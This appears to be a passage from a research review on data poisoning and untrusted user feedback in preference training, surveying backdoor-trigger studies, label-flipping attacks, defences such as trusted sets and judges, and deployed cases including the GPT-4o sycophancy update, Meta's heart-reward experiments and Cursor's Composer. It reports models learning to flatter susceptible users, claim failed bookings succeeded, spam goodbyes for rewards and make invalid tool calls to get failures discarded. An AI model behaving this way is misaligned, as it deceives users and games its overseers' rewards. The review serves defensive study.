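The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size. The largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of its training text, compared with 0.0035% for the smallest. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they used example conversations to fine-tune finished models to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

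These figures don't transfer directly to user feedback. Someone who poisons pretraining data writes whole documents that the model learns to reproduce word for word, while a user can only rate what the model produces. Preference tuning also usually keeps the model close to a reference version. The trigger phrase makes the attack easier because clean documents don't contain it, so the model never learns from them what should follow it. User feedback arrives late in training, whereas pretraining is followed by much more training. Further clean training gradually weakened one of the backdoors, but Souly and colleagues did not test whether any would survive realistic safety training.

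### Bounds on the poison needed

Theory seems to point the other way. Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, consider an attacker who adds comparisons to a fixed clean dataset in order to make the trained model adopt a chosen behaviour. The developer trains a reward model that scores answers by a weighted sum of features. One of their results is that, for single answers, the attacker needs at most about

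(cS² + 2nS)/0.278

false comparisons. Here n is the number of clean comparisons, S is the overall size of the weights that the attacker wants the reward model to learn, and c is the strength of a penalty that keeps weights small. With c = 1, S = 2.2 and a million clean comparisons, this comes to about 16 million.

However, this proves only that 16 million are enough, not that an attacker needs so many. Nika and colleagues also give a minimum number of false comparisons for DPO. It increases with the distance between the attacker's target and the reference model, but falls by one for each clean comparison. If the minimum is 360 with no clean data, it drops to zero once there are 360 clean comparisons. The theorems therefore don't show whether a large clean dataset protects the model.

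The 2nS term allows for all the clean comparisons working against the attacker. Suppose instead that the reward model has a separate weight for the subject under attack, and that no clean comparison concerns this subject. The clean data then don't affect that weight, so the bound of Nika and colleagues is the one for no clean data, cS²/0.278. With S as the size of this one weight, 18 false comparisons can raise it to 2.2, however many clean comparisons the developer has. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a score difference of 2.2 means a 90% preference for the attacker's answer.

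A real rater would need more than 18, because the attacker in this theorem knows everything about the training and can write both answers in each pair.

### Local and overall corruption rates

The local corruption rate is the share of ratings on a particular subject that are hostile. The next table shows how much it can differ from the overall rate when an attacker submits 200 false ratings about one security setting in a software library.

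| Ratings counted | Honest ratings | Corruption rate with 200 false ones |
|---|---|---|
| All subjects | 1,000,000 | 0.02% |
| Programming | 200,000 | 0.1% |
| The library | 2,000 | 9% |
| The security setting | 20 | 91% |

If every rating compares the same two answers, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry reward model assigns the attacker's choice a probability equal to the local rate. The row that applies depends on how the model generalises. The attacker wins easily if the model learns about the setting separately, but the 2,000 honest ratings still protect the model if it applies what it has learned about the whole library.

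This explains why dilution had so little effect in the experiments of Hillel and colleagues. They suggest that ordinary feedback is largely orthogonal to the attacker's, meaning it moves the model's weights in unrelated directions and so doesn't cancel the attack. Hardly any of the 10,000 ordinary examples can have been about the fake headlines. Adding them reduced the overall corruption rate to 1% but left the local rate, among examples about those headlines, close to 100%.

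*Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski, Severi and colleagues, 2020) makes a general version of this argument for classifiers. If a model learns about G groups separately from n examples, the smallest group has at most n/G examples, and about that many false ones are enough to mislead the model about it. For a million ratings spread over 10,000 subjects, that is at most about 100 false ratings. In one of the paper's experiments, adding 126 images raised the error on one group of CIFAR-10 pictures to 74%, with little change in accuracy on the others. The attack needs no trigger, so it affects people who use the model normally.

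Larger models may be more vulnerable. *Fragile Giants* (2024) found that they tend to rely more on the data about each group, which would make it easier to mislead them about one group at a time. A larger model might therefore learn about the security setting separately from the rest of the library, while a smaller one would treat them alike.

Narrow attacks also succeed more easily than broad ones in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model to score well on a reward model. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (2023) tested a trigger meant to unlock harmful answers on any topic and found RLHF "surprisingly robust". The attack failed when less than about 5% of the preference data was poisoned. Attacks concentrated on one topic often succeeded on that topic but seldom carried over to others.

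### When the overall share matters

Clean data protect a model when they are relevant to what the attacker wants to change. This is clearest when an attacker wants to make the model worse at everything, because the attacker then has to compete with all the clean data. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) corrupted part of the text used to pretrain language models and measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. The damage was approximately proportional to ε^a, where ε is the corrupted share. They prove that a would normally be 2 if the training loss varied smoothly with ε, so a tenth of the poison would do a hundredth of the damage. The exponents they measured were not whole numbers and changed with model size and training time.

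Well-known facts are also harder to change. *Layer of Truth* (2025) further pretrained models on text that contradicted facts they had already learned. The models came to prefer the false version 5–9% of the time when 10% of the text was poisoned, and 27–33% when half was. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) used ordinary-looking answers to make models favor a person, country or religion, and likewise found that the effect depended on the percentage of poisoned examples, not their absolute number.

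A reward model uses many of the same features to score answers on different subjects, so ratings on one subject can affect its scores on another. Honest ratings on related subjects therefore give a narrow subject some protection, but attackers can exploit the overlap too. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (Kusaka, Saito and colleagues, 2025) studies an annotator who can reverse preference labels but can't change the answers. When the features are fixed, a set of reversed labels affects the reward model only through the sum of the feature differences in those pairs. If one pair of answers differs by twice as much as another in the same features, reversing its label has the same effect as reversing the labels on two pairs like the other. Kusaka and colleagues use this to find smaller sets of reversed labels with the same effect. The reduction is largest when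 the dataset is much bigger than the number of features, because many different sets then have the same sum. A developer who watches only the ratings on a sensitive subject could therefore miss an attack carried out through ratings on other subjects.

### Where the trusted examples have to be

A trusted set that mirrors ordinary traffic will usually miss a narrow attack. In the security setting example, 20 in every million ratings from honest users are of answers about that setting. A release gate with 14,000 items drawn at random from honest traffic therefore has a 76% chance of containing none about it. In Hillel and colleagues' experiments, poisoning barely changed scores on a short test of general knowledge, so a gate based on such a test would have let the poisoned models through.

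Checking random ratings is only slightly better. A random sample of 10,000 of the million ratings would contain two of the attacker's 200 on average, and none 14% of the time. If honest users are wrong in 5% of their ratings, the sample would also contain about 500 honest mistakes, so two false ratings wouldn't stand out. But if the developer checks 30 of the 220 ratings about the security setting, about 27 will be false.

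The same applies to trusted examples used for training. If each trusted rating counts as much as 20 ordinary ones, ten trusted ratings about the security setting, together with the 20 honest ratings, would outweigh the attacker's 200, but ten about another subject would do almost nothing to counter the attack. The developer could wait for the feedback, train a trial version, find the subjects on which its answers have changed most, and check the ratings behind those changes, instead of paying to cover every subject in advance.

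Attacks with a trigger are harder to counter with clean examples, because clean examples on the right subject can strengthen them. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed a model to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers in reply to requests that mentioned the name Michael. The lists contained no German, and a second copy of the model trained on them alone never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists written for people with other names, the trained model gave German answers to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael. The effect disappeared when they used general instructions instead of the ordinary lists.

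The paper's explanation is that the poisoned examples alone don't show whether the German habit belongs to the task or to the name. When the model also sees clean examples of the same task without the name, it learns to tie the habit to the name. The attack needed about 500 poisoned examples among 100,000 clean ones, and the effect weakened again when there was so much clean data that the average training batch contained less than one poisoned example.

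A developer who adds trusted answers about the security setting might therefore remove the false advice from ordinary conversations but leave it in those that contain the trigger. Clarke and colleagues trained on example answers rather than ratings, so it's unclear how often this would happen in preference tuning. Trusted examples can counter a trigger only if at least some of them contain it. The developer doesn't know what the trigger is, so questions written by the developer's staff probably won't include it. The attacker's own prompts must include it, so checked and corrected copies of suspicious conversations are a better source of trusted examples for this purpose.

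## Experiments that add trusted data or trusted judges to training on user feedback

Training on user feedback can go wrong even without an attacker, because a model can learn which users reward bad answers. Williams and colleagues showed this in simulations. They then tried adding trusted safety data and having a second model screen the training examples, but neither remedy worked reliably.

### Four settings with simulated users

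Williams and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model from April 2024 that had already received safety training. A second language model simulated the users and rated each reply from 1 to 10.

| Setting | What the simulated user rewarded | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for a harmful habit, such as drinking or gambling | To encourage the habit |
| Booking | Apparent success (the booking tool always failed, but the user couldn't see the error) | To claim that the booking had gone through, or to talk the user out of it |
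| Advice on trying something risky | A good experience after trying it | To leave out the drawbacks, so that more users tried it |
| Political questions | Agreement | To agree with even extreme views |

In each round, the researchers collected 160 conversations, labelled the 10 highest-rated as thumbs-up and the 10 lowest-rated as thumbs-down, and trained the model on them with KTO. They repeated this until the ratings stopped rising. The original model rarely behaved badly, except sometimes in the advice setting, and it could find harmful replies only by producing them at random. Harmful behaviour still appeared within a few rounds.

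At first, every simulated user rewarded the harmful behaviour. The researchers then made the therapy setting more realistic by adding users who preferred good advice. The model saw a short profile of each user, which described susceptible users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. This also happened when the profiles didn't call anyone gullible.

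By the 1/√k rule, a developer with 100 trusted items would have kept all of this feedback, because only 2% of it was bad. But the local corruption rate among susceptible users was 100%, and the model could distinguish them from other users, so it could learn different behavior for each group instead of a compromise between them. Training only on the extremes probably made the problem worse. A batch of 160 conversations includes about three susceptible users on average, and if they give the highest ratings, they supply three of the ten positive examples.

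Public benchmarks for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and toxicity mostly failed to detect the problem. Scores often barely changed even when all users were susceptible, and when 2% were susceptible, scores were the same as before training. When the researchers had a trained model write out its reasoning before answering, the reasoning almost never led it to avoid the harmful behaviour. The model usually justified encouraging a bad habit as good for the user.

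Williams and colleagues found similar behaviour in Gemma-2 models, also from 2024, with up to 27 billion parameters. They ran no tests with real users, and they acknowledge that parts of the simulation are unrealistic, such as a tool that always fails. The experiments therefore show that this kind of targeting can emerge, but not how often it would happen in a real product.

### Adding safety data

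The first remedy was to add examples from two public collections of human safety judgements, HH-RLHF and SafeRLHF, to every round of training. In the therapy setting, this barely reduced the harmful behaviour, even when safety data made up 75% of the training examples. The added data improved benchmark scores, so the model looked safer on benchmarks while still encouraging susceptible users' bad habits.

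There were three trusted examples for every user-rated one, so the trusted data had plenty of weight. It probably failed because it didn't cover the situations that the model was exploiting. Williams and colleagues make this argument about benchmarks, whose questions may never trigger behaviour that the model has learned for a particular kind of user. The same reasoning applies to training data, because a judgement about an unrelated dangerous request teaches the model little about how to answer an insecure man who wants an excuse to keep smoking.

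Trusted examples on the right topic may not be enough either. In the 2% experiment, good feedback from 98% of users on the same therapy topics didn't protect the other 2%. The trusted examples would probably have to include conversations with susceptible users, which the researchers did not test. A random sample of 100 therapy conversations would include two such users on average, and none 13% of the time. To find 50, a developer would have to check about 2,500 random conversations or search for these users deliberately.

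There is some evidence that broader safety data can work. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) cites a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which models learned to cheat in a company's real training environments. More diverse safety training was one of several remedies that worked. This result fits the coverage explanation, but the cheating did not involve learning to please susceptible users.

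### Letting a second model veto examples

For the second remedy, Williams and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini read the conversations before training and remove those it judged harmful, whatever rating the user had given. They tried a general instruction to look for harm, a longer set of principles, and a five-point scale on which any score above 2 led to removal. In a fourth version, they used the conversations judged harmful as negative examples instead of removing them.

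The vetoes often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version was best in every setting, and using the five-point scale with negative examples didn't combine their benefits. In the booking setting, vetoes stopped the model from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded. The model instead learned to discourage users from booking, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. The judge didn't catch this, and a developer would find it harder to notice than the false claims.

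A judge can remove most of the harmful examples and still leave many among the positive examples used for training. Suppose 50 of 160 conversations contain a harmful reply that the user loved, and the judge catches 90% of them. If the five it misses have the highest ratings among the remaining conversations, they make up half of the ten positive examples. Training then favours replies that please users and that the judge fails to catch.

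In the therapy and political settings, the judge could recognise the trained model's replies as harmful, but the model had learned to give them from borderline examples that passed the filter. The judge might therefore have worked better as a check on the trained model before release than as a filter, if it read conversations like those used in training. It would have helped less in the booking and advice settings, where it often failed to recognise the trained model's behaviour as harmful.

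### Later experiments

Eshuijs and colleagues repeated three of the settings with 11 models from 2023 and 2024, ranging from 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters. Half of the simulated users were susceptible. The researchers measured how much more harmfully each model treated susceptible users than others.

Larger models did less harm in the therapy setting (a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and harm) but more in the advice and political settings (0.81 and 0.72). To find out why, the researchers changed the advice setting step by step. Telling the model that it was a therapist removed the link between size and greater harm. The results came close to those in the therapy setting once the profiles also described users as vulnerable and users' writing styles no longer differed. Larger models seem to respond more carefully to an explicit warning that a user is vulnerable, but they are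 also better at noticing from a user's tone that the user wants approval.

Safety training before the experiment provided some protection. In the therapy setting, two 7-billion-parameter models without safety training became about as harmful as the smallest chat models. But a developer could not have predicted the outcome from a model's initial behavior. Qwen1.5 models with 4, 7 and 14 billion parameters all initially treated both kinds of user alike, but the 4-billion-parameter model ended up more harmful than the two smallest Qwen1.5 models.

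The choice of training algorithm may matter too. Eshuijs and colleagues used GRPO, which generates several replies to the same prompt and learns from the differences in their scores. They argue that this mostly reinforces behaviour the model already produces regularly, whereas the selection method Williams and colleagues used can pick out a rare harmful reply from 160 conversations. Eshuijs and colleagues did not retest either remedy, and it's unclear how their results apply to the much larger models of late 2026. Researchers have since tried other remedies, and *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) mentions rewards aimed specifically at deception and signals from models that monitor themselves.

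Kongsilp's experiments with nightly training are a longer test of judges. The online-shopping runs used a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. In the first comparison, simulated users reacted plainly to the result. The model scored 13 out of 100 before training.

| Judge | Average score after 14 days |
|---|---|
| The true outcome of each purchase | 63 |
| The user's stated verdict, read without error | 42 |
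| The model itself | 27 |
| The model itself, given the user's reaction | 23 |
| No training | 14 |

Models that judged themselves improved for about a week and then got worse. In a separate year-long test, models that also received the user's reaction peaked at an average score of 52 and ended at 5, while a model trained on true outcomes ended at 61. The true-outcome judge effectively provides a trusted label for every attempt, which is unrealistic in practice, so its score is an upper bound.

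Kongsilp also built separate judges that read the user's reaction and stayed fixed during training. With more realistic users, one version misread polite remarks such as "thanks for trying" as approval. In three of five runs, it accepted one to three such failures on the first night, and the model stopped completing purchases and never recovered. The next version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. It misread 1% of polite complaints and abandoned attempts as success, down from 16%. Four of its five runs scored 53–60 after two weeks, close to the ceiling, but the fifth collapsed after the judge accepted one failure.

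By day 60 the four successful runs had fallen to between 9 and 22, although the accepted examples were still mostly correct. Kongsilp attributes the decline to a shortage of accepted examples. A strict judge therefore needs a large supply of feedback to choose from. One false example would have less effect on a larger model trained on bigger batches, so the collapses may be specific to this small system.

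Feedback that is merely vague seems to do less damage. In *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025), GPT-5-nano wrote two critiques of each answer, one in the style of a professional reviewer and one in the style of an ordinary user. Training on the user-style critiques raised maths scores by 5.8 points, 2.5 points less than training on the reviewer-style critiques. Since the same model wrote both critiques at once, the experiment tests the effect of imprecise wording, not ignorance or bad motives.

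### Estimating each rater's reliability

A developer can also try to work out which raters to trust from the ratings themselves. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, learn a trust value α_k for each rater together with the reward model. The probability that rater k prefers A to B is

σ(α_k × (r(A) − r(B))),

which is the Bradley–Terry model with one extra factor. A positive α_k means that the rater tends to agree with the reward model, and a value near zero means that the ratings carry little information. If α_k is negative, the method reverses the rater's preferences and learns from them. A rater who consistently picks the worse answer is then as useful as one who picks the better one.

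The researchers tested this on simulated robots, with four raters who each judged different pairs of movements. In one task, a robot arm had to sweep an object into a hole. When one rater was systematically hostile, the robot trained with this method succeeded about 85% of the time, compared with 100% for training on the true reward. The best of three rival methods succeeded about half as often as this method, and the other two almost never succeeded. When that rater answered at random instead, all the methods learned something and the differences were smaller.

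Hostile raters were sometimes more useful than random ones. In a walking task with two reliable raters and 500 comparisons, the average score was 263 with three random raters added and 533 when one of those three was replaced by a hostile rater. The advantage disappeared by 3,000 comparisons.

The method uses no trusted labels, so it depends on reliable raters outnumbering hostile ones. Reversing every reward and every trust value leaves the predicted preferences unchanged, so the ratings alone can't show which version is right. Hosseini and colleagues start with a reward of zero for everything and equal trust in everyone, so the larger group determines which version the method learns. In simulations, the method learned the right version in all 200 runs with three reliable raters and one hostile one, and the wrong version in all 200 runs with one reliable rater and three hostile ones.

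A very small trusted set could solve this problem, as it can when an attacker has made a vote look evenly split. Hosseini and colleagues suggest using an outside reference for this in future work but have not tested one.

The method suits a small panel of regular raters better than the users of a chatbot, because even the smallest of the walking tests used about 100 comparisons per rater. It also gives each rater a single trust value, so, as with the influence limiter, an attacker can earn trust on one subject and abuse it on another. The method has more trouble using the answers of a hostile rater who reverses only some of them. In simulations, it gave such raters little weight or a slightly positive weight instead of reversing their ratings.

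Hosseini and colleagues describe several related methods for language models. Reliability-aware preference learning weights each judgement by its estimated reliability when training the reward model. RE-PO alternates between estimating how reliable the raters are and estimating which of their labels are correct. Another method, by Czempin and colleagues, learns how expert each rater is and uses a trusted set to choose between versions of the reward model saved during training.

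### Correcting the loss for false labels

Instead of judging the raters, a developer can change the training loss to allow for false labels. If a comparison has a probability ε of being reversed and honest users prefer A with probability p, the observed share of preferences for A is

q = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p).

A developer who knows ε can solve this for p, which gives p = (q − ε)/(1 − 2ε).

In 2018, Hendrycks and colleagues used trusted labels to estimate error rates of this kind for classifiers. They trained a first classifier on the untrusted labels, compared its predictions with the trusted labels to see how often each class was mistaken for another, and built those rates into the loss for a second classifier. For preferences, suppose a certain kind of flattering answer wins 60% of user comparisons, and 100 trusted comparisons of the same kind show that users reverse the correct preference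 30% of the time. The corrected win rate is then 75%. The 30% estimate has a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points, which makes the corrected win rate uncertain by about 6 points.

In 2018, Ren and colleagues used a trusted set to learn a weight for each training example. At every step, they gave more weight to examples that would reduce the error on the trusted set and none to examples that would increase it. FLTrust later weighted whole clients in a similar way. More recent methods for preference data either use trusted labels to correct the training signal directly, as Frankel and colleagues do, or try to work without trusted labels.

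Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, take the second approach with a method called FA-DPO. It puts the formula for q into the DPO loss, but with a different ε for each comparison. A simple statistical model predicts ε from the length of the answers, how predictable their wording is, and how far apart the language model's own scores for them are. Training alternates between this model and the language model. Compared with ordinary DPO, the strength of each training example is multiplied by

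(1 − 2ε)p / ((1 − 2ε)p + ε).

This factor is 1 when ε = 0 and falls to zero at ε = 0.5, where the label carries no information. Above 0.5 it is negative, so training favours the answer labelled worse.

Xu and colleagues reversed up to 40% of the labels in public preference data and tested how often the trained models picked the better answer in clean pairs. The results below are for UltraFeedback, a set of AI-generated preferences.

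| Model | Labels reversed | Ordinary DPO | Best rival method | FA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 0% | 68% | 71% | 73% |
| Pythia-1B | 40% | 52% | 54% | 71% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20% | 74% | 76% | 79% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40% | 65% | 67% | 79% |
| Mistral-7B | 40% | 62% | 64% | 78% |

Accuracy on Llama-3.1-8B didn't fall when the share of reversed labels doubled, but the test suited the method. The researchers reversed labels by a fixed rule based on features of the answers, including length, and FA-DPO then used length to predict which labels were false. An attacker can instead choose comparisons with nothing unusual about their length.

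Without trusted labels, there is also no general way to separate ε from p. If 60% of labels favor A, honest users could prefer A 60% of the time with no false labels, or they could prefer it 90% of the time with 37.5% of labels reversed. FA-DPO separates the two by assuming that errors follow a simple pattern. Xu and colleagues prove that their method learns the error rates correctly if the language model already predicts true preferences accurately, which is what the developer is trying to achieve. A few hundred trusted comparisons could test whether the predicted error rates are right.

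*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* takes a more cautious approach and doesn't try to identify false labels. If the model scores answers by a weighted sum of fixed features, reversing a label always changes that pair's contribution to training by the same amount, in proportion to

β × (length of the difference between the two answers' features),

where β is a DPO setting. The developer can therefore calculate before training how much damage each reversed label could do. One version of the defence removes the K pairs with the greatest potential for damage, and a softer version reduces their weight. K must be at least the number of labels that an attacker may have reversed. The defence uses no trusted labels, but its guarantee fails if K is too low, and a K that is too high wastes good data.

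The main experiment used 160,000 comparisons from the discussion site Reddit, 30% of them reversed. Each trained model's score was how far its choices differed from those of a model trained on clean data, with zero meaning no difference. When the attacker reversed the pairs that could do the most damage, the score was 0.155 for ordinary DPO, 0.064 for the softer defence and 0.018 for removing pairs. Removing pairs helped much less against an attacker who aimed for a particular behaviour. A standard penalty on large changes to the model gave 0.130, and adding the removal of pairs lowered this only to 0.118.

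Neither method is a good defence against a few hundred false ratings about one subject. FA-DPO would need some feature that distinguishes the false ratings from the rest. Removing the 200 pairs whose two answers differ most would probably miss an attacker's 200 pairs, because the attacker can pick answers that differ by an ordinary amount.

### Where to spend expert labels

A developer who can afford a fixed number of expert labels can use them on random cases, cases where the model is uncertain, or cases that strongly influence training.

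Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2025), in *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compared the first two options. Four simulated trainers, who were right 90%, 80%, 60% and 30% of the time, judged a learner's actions. The method estimated each trainer's reliability as it went, and asked the trainers about either random actions or actions taken when the learner was least sure which was best. The learner also received an ordinary reward from its environment.

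In simple grid games, asking about uncertain actions helped most when success depended on a few critical moves. In the hardest version of a game about crossing a frozen lake, asking about uncertain actions gave an average score of 26 over all of training, compared with 19 for asking about random ones. In a taxi game with many good routes, the choice made almost no difference. The researchers also tested insulin dosing on three virtual patients with type 1 diabetes, measuring the share of time that blood sugar stayed within a healthy range.

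| Virtual patient | No feedback | Random actions | Uncertain actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child | 37% | 50% | 54% |
| Adolescent | 46% | 70% | 76% |
| Adult | 61% | 80% | 89% |

Most of the improvement came from having feedback at all, but choosing uncertain cases added another five to eight points without requiring more labels. These tasks are far simpler than training a language model, and the learner stored a separate value for every situation instead of generalising between them. Erskine and colleagues did not test high-influence cases.

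Checking the cases where the reward model is most uncertain is a poor defence against poisoning, because a successful attack leaves the model confident. In the security-setting example, the model can end up assigning 91% probability to the attacker's answer, so a developer using this method would first check the many questions on which honest users are evenly divided. The developer is more likely to find the attack by checking the subjects on which training has changed the model most.

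The same approach could reveal the harm in the therapy experiment. Susceptible users clearly like the answers they get, so their ratings don't look uncertain. But the model switches from discouraging a habit to encouraging it when it advises them. A developer could give the old and new versions of the model the same real conversations and have experts read those where the answers differ most. Williams and colleagues similarly recommend inspecting suspicious outputs from conversations like those used in training.

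Measuring influence requires a trial training run, and the choice of measure matters. The defence that removes high-impact pairs ranks them by how much damage a reversed label could do in any direction, which may be why it helped little against an attacker with a specific target. A developer who also wants to estimate and subtract the overall bias needs to check some randomly chosen cases.

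## What deployed systems show

In April 2025, when about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, training on user approval taught it to flatter people. Simulations can show that such training may have this effect, but not that it does in real products.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday staff could see something was wrong, and late that night they changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday they started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

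In the longer of its two accounts, OpenAI traces the problem to several changes combined in one update. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to training as an extra reward signal. Others involved fresher data and ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

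For example, suppose the primary signal scores a frank answer 0.20 higher than a flattering one, and each of three changes raises the flattering answer's score by 0.08. With any one change, the frank answer still leads by 0.12. With all three, the flattering answer leads by 0.04, and training starts to favour it. A developer who tested the changes one at a time would miss this reversal.

The combined version generally did well on OpenAI's standard tests before release, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered harm by malicious users. In a small live trial, users seemed to like the new version, but some expert testers, who try out each new model by hand, said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the users' reactions, and later described this as "the wrong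 call".

OpenAI therefore gave user approval too much weight both in training, where the thumbs ratings and the other changes outweighed the primary signal, and at release, where users' reactions outweighed the experts' doubts. The release decision could not easily correct the training error because OpenAI's live trials also count thumbs ratings, along with side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. A model that has learned to win thumbs-ups will tend to do well in such a trial whether or not its answers are better. A larger trial would not have helped, because more votes don't remove a bias that users share.

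The expert testers' doubts were not strong evidence, because they were vague, nobody had explicitly asked the testers to look for sycophancy, and some were more worried about tone and style. But the testers knew OpenAI's written standard for how its models should behave, which discourages sycophancy. OpenAI could have had them check a few hundred conversations for specific faults before deciding whether to release the update.

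### What OpenAI changed and what it didn't publish

Most of the changes OpenAI announced concern releases. It began adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also promised to treat deception, invented facts, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence is testers' judgement and the live trial looks good. It said it would give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try a new version before everyone else.

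OpenAI said less about training. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the shorter account, it blamed the sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction" instead. In *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), OpenAI said it cared more about whether people had done what they came to do than about clicks or time spent. It also looks at whether they come back daily, weekly or monthly.

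A single flattering answer is less likely to bring a user back than to get a thumbs-up, but return visits are still untrusted feedback because people who depend on constant reassurance will also return. Among users of Meta's assistant, Han and colleagues found that a 10-point increase in the share of messages a person marked with a heart on the first day was associated with 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that long-term measures partly reward the same behaviour as short-term ones.

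OpenAI did not publish the weights it gave its reward signals, the number of ratings, the size of the live trial, or how often either version flattered users. It also did not report training the same model without the thumbs ratings for comparison. It calls its explanation an early assessment and says that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. The case is therefore good evidence that the release process failed, but much weaker evidence about how much the ratings contributed.

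It's also unclear how new this use of ratings was. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, was surprised that OpenAI seemed to be using them this way for the first time, after collecting them for a couple of years. But the shorter account describes thumbs ratings as a normal part of how OpenAI teaches its models. Both could be true if OpenAI had used ratings less directly for earlier models, for example to select training examples.

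### A live comparison of weights

Han and colleagues provide the comparison missing from OpenAI's account. They trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that differed only in the weight given to predicted heart reactions, then randomly assigned users of Meta's assistant to each. Each version answered at least a million prompts.

| Weight on hearts | Hearts from users | Helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
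|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (baseline) | (baseline) | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Hearts are so rare that the 28% increase amounts to about 280 more per million messages. The model gained them by saying "bye" in about 20,800 more messages per million. In some conversations it said goodbye in every turn, especially when the user's message was unclear.

Han and colleagues report visible reward hacking only at the higher weight, 0.3. But even at 0.1, messages containing "bye" nearly tripled, and the model asked about half as many follow-up questions as before. The benefit at 0.1 is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.7% to 19% for the increase in hearts. That calculation treats every prompt as independent although the researchers randomised by user, so the true interval is probably wider and may include zero. The evidence for an increase at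 0.3 is much stronger.

The training design may have made the problem worse. Each reward model scored answers to its own set of prompts, so the helpfulness model didn't score the answers that were rewarded for predicted hearts. Han and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, rewarding predicted hearts only when an answer also scores highly on helpfulness, so that a pointless goodbye would get no reward.

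Because users seldom reward a refusal, the heart-predicting model learned to penalise refusals, including valid ones. The researchers also tried removing such examples with a simple safety classifier, but this helped only marginally, so they kept the examples and relied on the separate safety reward. That reward didn't fully compensate, as safety scores fell by similar amounts at both weights. A safety reward also doesn't address false answers that sound harmless, and the heart-predicting model was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones.

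Nie and colleagues, who trained Meta's chat characters, decided that predictions of user reactions were unsuitable as a direct reward. The predictors favoured long answers and goodbyes, and they also relied on shortcuts. Romantic role-play and image requests drew different ratios of positive to negative reactions, so a predictor could do well by recognising the topic. It could also use how satisfied the user had seemed earlier in the conversation. None of this was obvious from the scores, which rose over several versions and agreed closely with the reward model trained on annotators' preferences.

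Users still influence the model when their ratings are kept out of the reward, because the model also learns from conversations with them. Nie and colleagues deleted all emojis from the answers before the reward model scored them, so the reward couldn't favour emojis. The average number of emojis per answer still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. They attribute the rise to the model's tendency to copy the style of earlier messages, and now clean the conversations as well as the reward.

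### How Composer learned to avoid bad rewards

Cursor relies much more heavily on user behaviour, which supplies the rewards for each new version of Composer. Jackson and colleagues report that delays fell by 10.3%, in addition to the small improvements in edits kept and dissatisfied follow-ups. They give no sample size or margin of error for any of these figures, which are for Composer 1.5. Cursor has since released Composer 2 and 2.5.

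Jackson and colleagues also describe two ways Composer learned to avoid bad rewards. One involved tool calls, the commands Composer uses to read files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call, so training penalised other failures but never invalid calls. Composer therefore learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as negative examples.

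Any developer who filters training data according to what the model did risks teaching the model to get its failures discarded, if the discarded conversations would otherwise have lowered the reward.

In the other case, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because part of its reward depended on its edits and it received no penalty for code it didn't write. Such questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but the reward function didn't increase the incentive to edit as edits became rarer. Cursor's staff noticed the falling edit rate through monitoring and changed the reward before the rate fell much further.

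Cursor had deliberately used a similar incentive in its autocomplete model, Tab, which gets a reward of zero when it suggests nothing. According to Jackson and colleagues, the retrained Tab made 21% fewer suggestions and users accepted them 28% more often. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, users accepted roughly as many suggestions as before. Users lose little when an autocomplete model suggests nothing, but a coding agent that avoids the hard parts of a job is much less useful.

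The clarifying questions also show why the share of edits kept is a risky measure of success. Suppose Composer makes 80 easy edits, of which users keep 90%, and 20 risky ones, of which they keep 40%. Users then keep 80% of all edits. If Composer replaces every risky edit with a question, the figure rises to 90%, although Composer now does less of the work. Cursor needs to watch the number of edits as well as the share that users keep.

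### Whether users expose cheating

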